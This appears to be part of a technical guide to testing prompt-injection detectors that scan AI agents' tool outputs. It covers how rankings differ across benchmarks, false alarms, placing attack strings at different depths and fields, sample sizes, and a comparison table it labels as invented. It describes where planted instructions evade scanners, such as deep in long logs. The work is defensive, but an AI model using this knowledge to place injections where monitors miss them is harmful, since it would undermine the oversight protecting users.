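A detector's performance on one benchmark was a poor guide to its detection rate on another. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.01 between these two benchmarks and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Rankings by false alarms were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

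The training data explains part of this. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts outside any tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of outputs with the other nine, so training on the attacks' wording gave it no advantage. The five Horizon-Labs training sources that Liu checked contained none of the attacks, but they did contain other instructions planted in documents and tool responses. This suggests choosing a detector whose training texts look like the agent's tool outputs.

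Most detectors also missed most of the attacks in BIPIA that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

### How format and source change the results

Markup and field names can cause false alarms by themselves. When Liu stripped markup from harmless software documentation, the share PIGuard flagged fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. On AgentDojo, removing the field names and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

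These steps add little overhead and are worth trying, but they didn't make a weak detector effective. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

The comparison uses fixed attacks and simulated tools that return tidy records. Its sets of harmless outputs are also small for setting thresholds. The 1% threshold on AgentDojo depends on about six of 585 harmless outputs, and a few high scores among them made the Llama judge's result very uncertain (95% interval 27% to 75%).

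False-positive rates from simulated tools don't carry over to long documents. Heimann and colleagues ran eleven detectors on 683 private and 510 public contracts, and flagged a contract if any window scored above 0.5. The Horizon-Labs detector flagged 15.4% of the private contracts and 11.8% of the public ones, while Prompt Guard 2 86M flagged 1.0% and 0.2%.

On LongPIBench, by contrast, Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless documents, depending on the task. The two teams tested different documents and may also have run the detector differently, so neither team's result is a safe estimate of how often it would flag harmless server logs.

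### A test for the whole scanner

1. **Collect harmless outputs from the agent's own tools.** Recorded tool calls that the builder can run again are a good source. A person should check any output that scores high, since it may contain a real injection.
2. **Split them into a calibration set and a test set.** Logs from the same day or versions of the same page belong in the same set, because near copies make the test too easy.
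3. **Set the thresholds on the calibration set** for each tool and length group, then freeze them along with the window settings and any judge's prompt.
4. **Place published benchmark strings in the test outputs.** Suitable depths are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of the way through, with some strings across a window boundary. The test should cover every field that outsiders can write to, and several output lengths. The string has to go in before the tool formats its output, so that line breaks and escape characters come out as they would in use.
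5. **Run the complete scanner**, including its conversion, window selection, budget limit and time-out.
6. **Record** detection, false alarms per output, cost and delay for every combination of depth, field and length.

Each injected output needs two harmless versions for comparison, the original and a copy with a harmless passage of the same length in the same place as the attack. Heimann and colleagues used this design and found a weakness in Horizon-Labs. In contracts whose clean version it had not flagged, Horizon-Labs flagged 54% of the copies with attacks in legal language, counting only attacks that it detected when given them alone. It also flagged 38% of the copies with harmless insertions, so some of its apparent detections were reactions to any added text.

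Scoring the attack string both alone and inside a document shows why a detector misses it. Protect AI's first model detected three of four explicit attacks when they were the only text in the window, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them. Shorter windows might help when a detector catches the string only on its own. If it misses the string even then, the builder needs a different detector.

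A trivial baseline is worth including too. Heimann and colleagues wrote five text patterns that flagged at most 0.3% of clean contracts and caught 22.2% of attacks. None of the eleven detectors both caught more attacks and flagged fewer clean contracts.

*LongGuard* (2026), which tests models that screen for unsafe content, uses a similar grid with lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. It builds the long texts from Wikipedia passages, after removing any that at least one of several screening models flagged as unsafe. This filtering helps measure misses, because a flag then almost certainly comes from the planted text. Measuring false alarms requires unfiltered outputs, because the filter removes the passages that cause them.

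A full grid of seven depths, five fields and three lengths has 105 combinations, or 31,500 injected outputs at 300 per combination. The scanner can avoid most of the work if each injected string replaces a stretch of text with the same number of tokens, because only one or two windows then change and it can reuse its stored scores for the others. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model then scores at most 63,000 windows, which takes 1.6 hours on one A100. The builder still has to run some outputs from start to finish to measure delay and catch software errors.

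A judge's average delay per call is a poor guide to how long users wait. In Lan and colleagues' test, the GPT-5.5 judge took 3.9 seconds on average, but one call in twenty took longer than 6.6 seconds. A cascade that sends 25 windows of a log to this judge in parallel has to wait for the slowest call. If the delays are independent, at least one call takes longer than 6.6 seconds in 72% of such logs.

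The test report should give the result for the worst combination alongside the average, because an attacker who can choose where to write will look for that combination. Averages also depend on the mix of test cases. BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks in Lan and colleagues' test, so their overall figures are weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

### How many trials

If a scanner misses a share r of injections, it catches all of N independent ones with probability (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

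r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3 / N.

If the scanner misses nothing in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 1%. With no misses in only 50 trials, that upper limit is about 6%, and with three misses in 300 it is about 2.6%.

The same rule applies to false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.9%. Even a much lower rate would matter on a log that the scanner divides into hundreds of windows, because each window could trigger a false alarm.

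The trials have to be independent, and in large tests they often aren't. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns against counting repeated runs on the same case as separate evidence. Inserting one string at 300 positions in one log tests the effect of position well, but reveals little about other wordings or logs. The 300 trials should come from as many different strings and outputs as possible.

The uncertainty is larger for detection rates further from 100%. Liu and colleagues calculate a margin of up to 9.6 percentage points for 100 documents. With 300 trials and a rate of 70%, the margin is about 5 points.

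Small samples also make the worst combination look worse than it is. If the true detection rate were 70% in all 105 combinations and each had 50 trials, chance alone would push the lowest result to about 54%. The builder should retest the worst few combinations with new strings and outputs before deciding that a particular field or depth is weak.

However large the test, the detection rate on fixed attacks is only an upper bound on the rate against attackers who adapt to the scanner. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and got past them all, most of them more than 90% of the time. This limitation doesn't apply to false-positive rates on harmless text.

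### Comparing two scanners on the same budget

Suppose each scanner may use 3.7 seconds of one A100 per output. Scanner A runs the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on up to 40 windows, and scanner B runs the smaller model on up to 190. Both choose windows at random when an output is too long, and both have thresholds set for 1% false alarms per output. **All the results in this table are invented.**

| Measurement | Scanner A | Scanner B |
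|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Injections caught, web page of 5 windows | 81% | 62% |
| Injections caught, documentation page of 49 windows | 64% | 58% |
| Injections caught, backup log of 391 windows | 8% | 25% |
| Average of the three lengths | 51% | 48% |
| Worst combination: file names in the log | 6% | 19% |
| GPU time per log | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| Delay, 95th percentile / slowest | 3.9 s / 4.6 s | 3.9 s / 4.4 s |

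With 300 trials at each length, the 3-point difference between the averages could be due to chance, but the differences on web pages and logs are too large for that. Scanner A has the better detector, but on the log it reads only a tenth of the windows. Scanner B reads nearly half of them, which more than makes up for its weaker detector.

A is better for an agent that mostly fetches short web pages, while B is better for the backup log, though it still misses three in four injections there. A builder who can run both models could use A for outputs of up to 40 windows and B for much longer ones, and test lengths in between to find where B becomes better.
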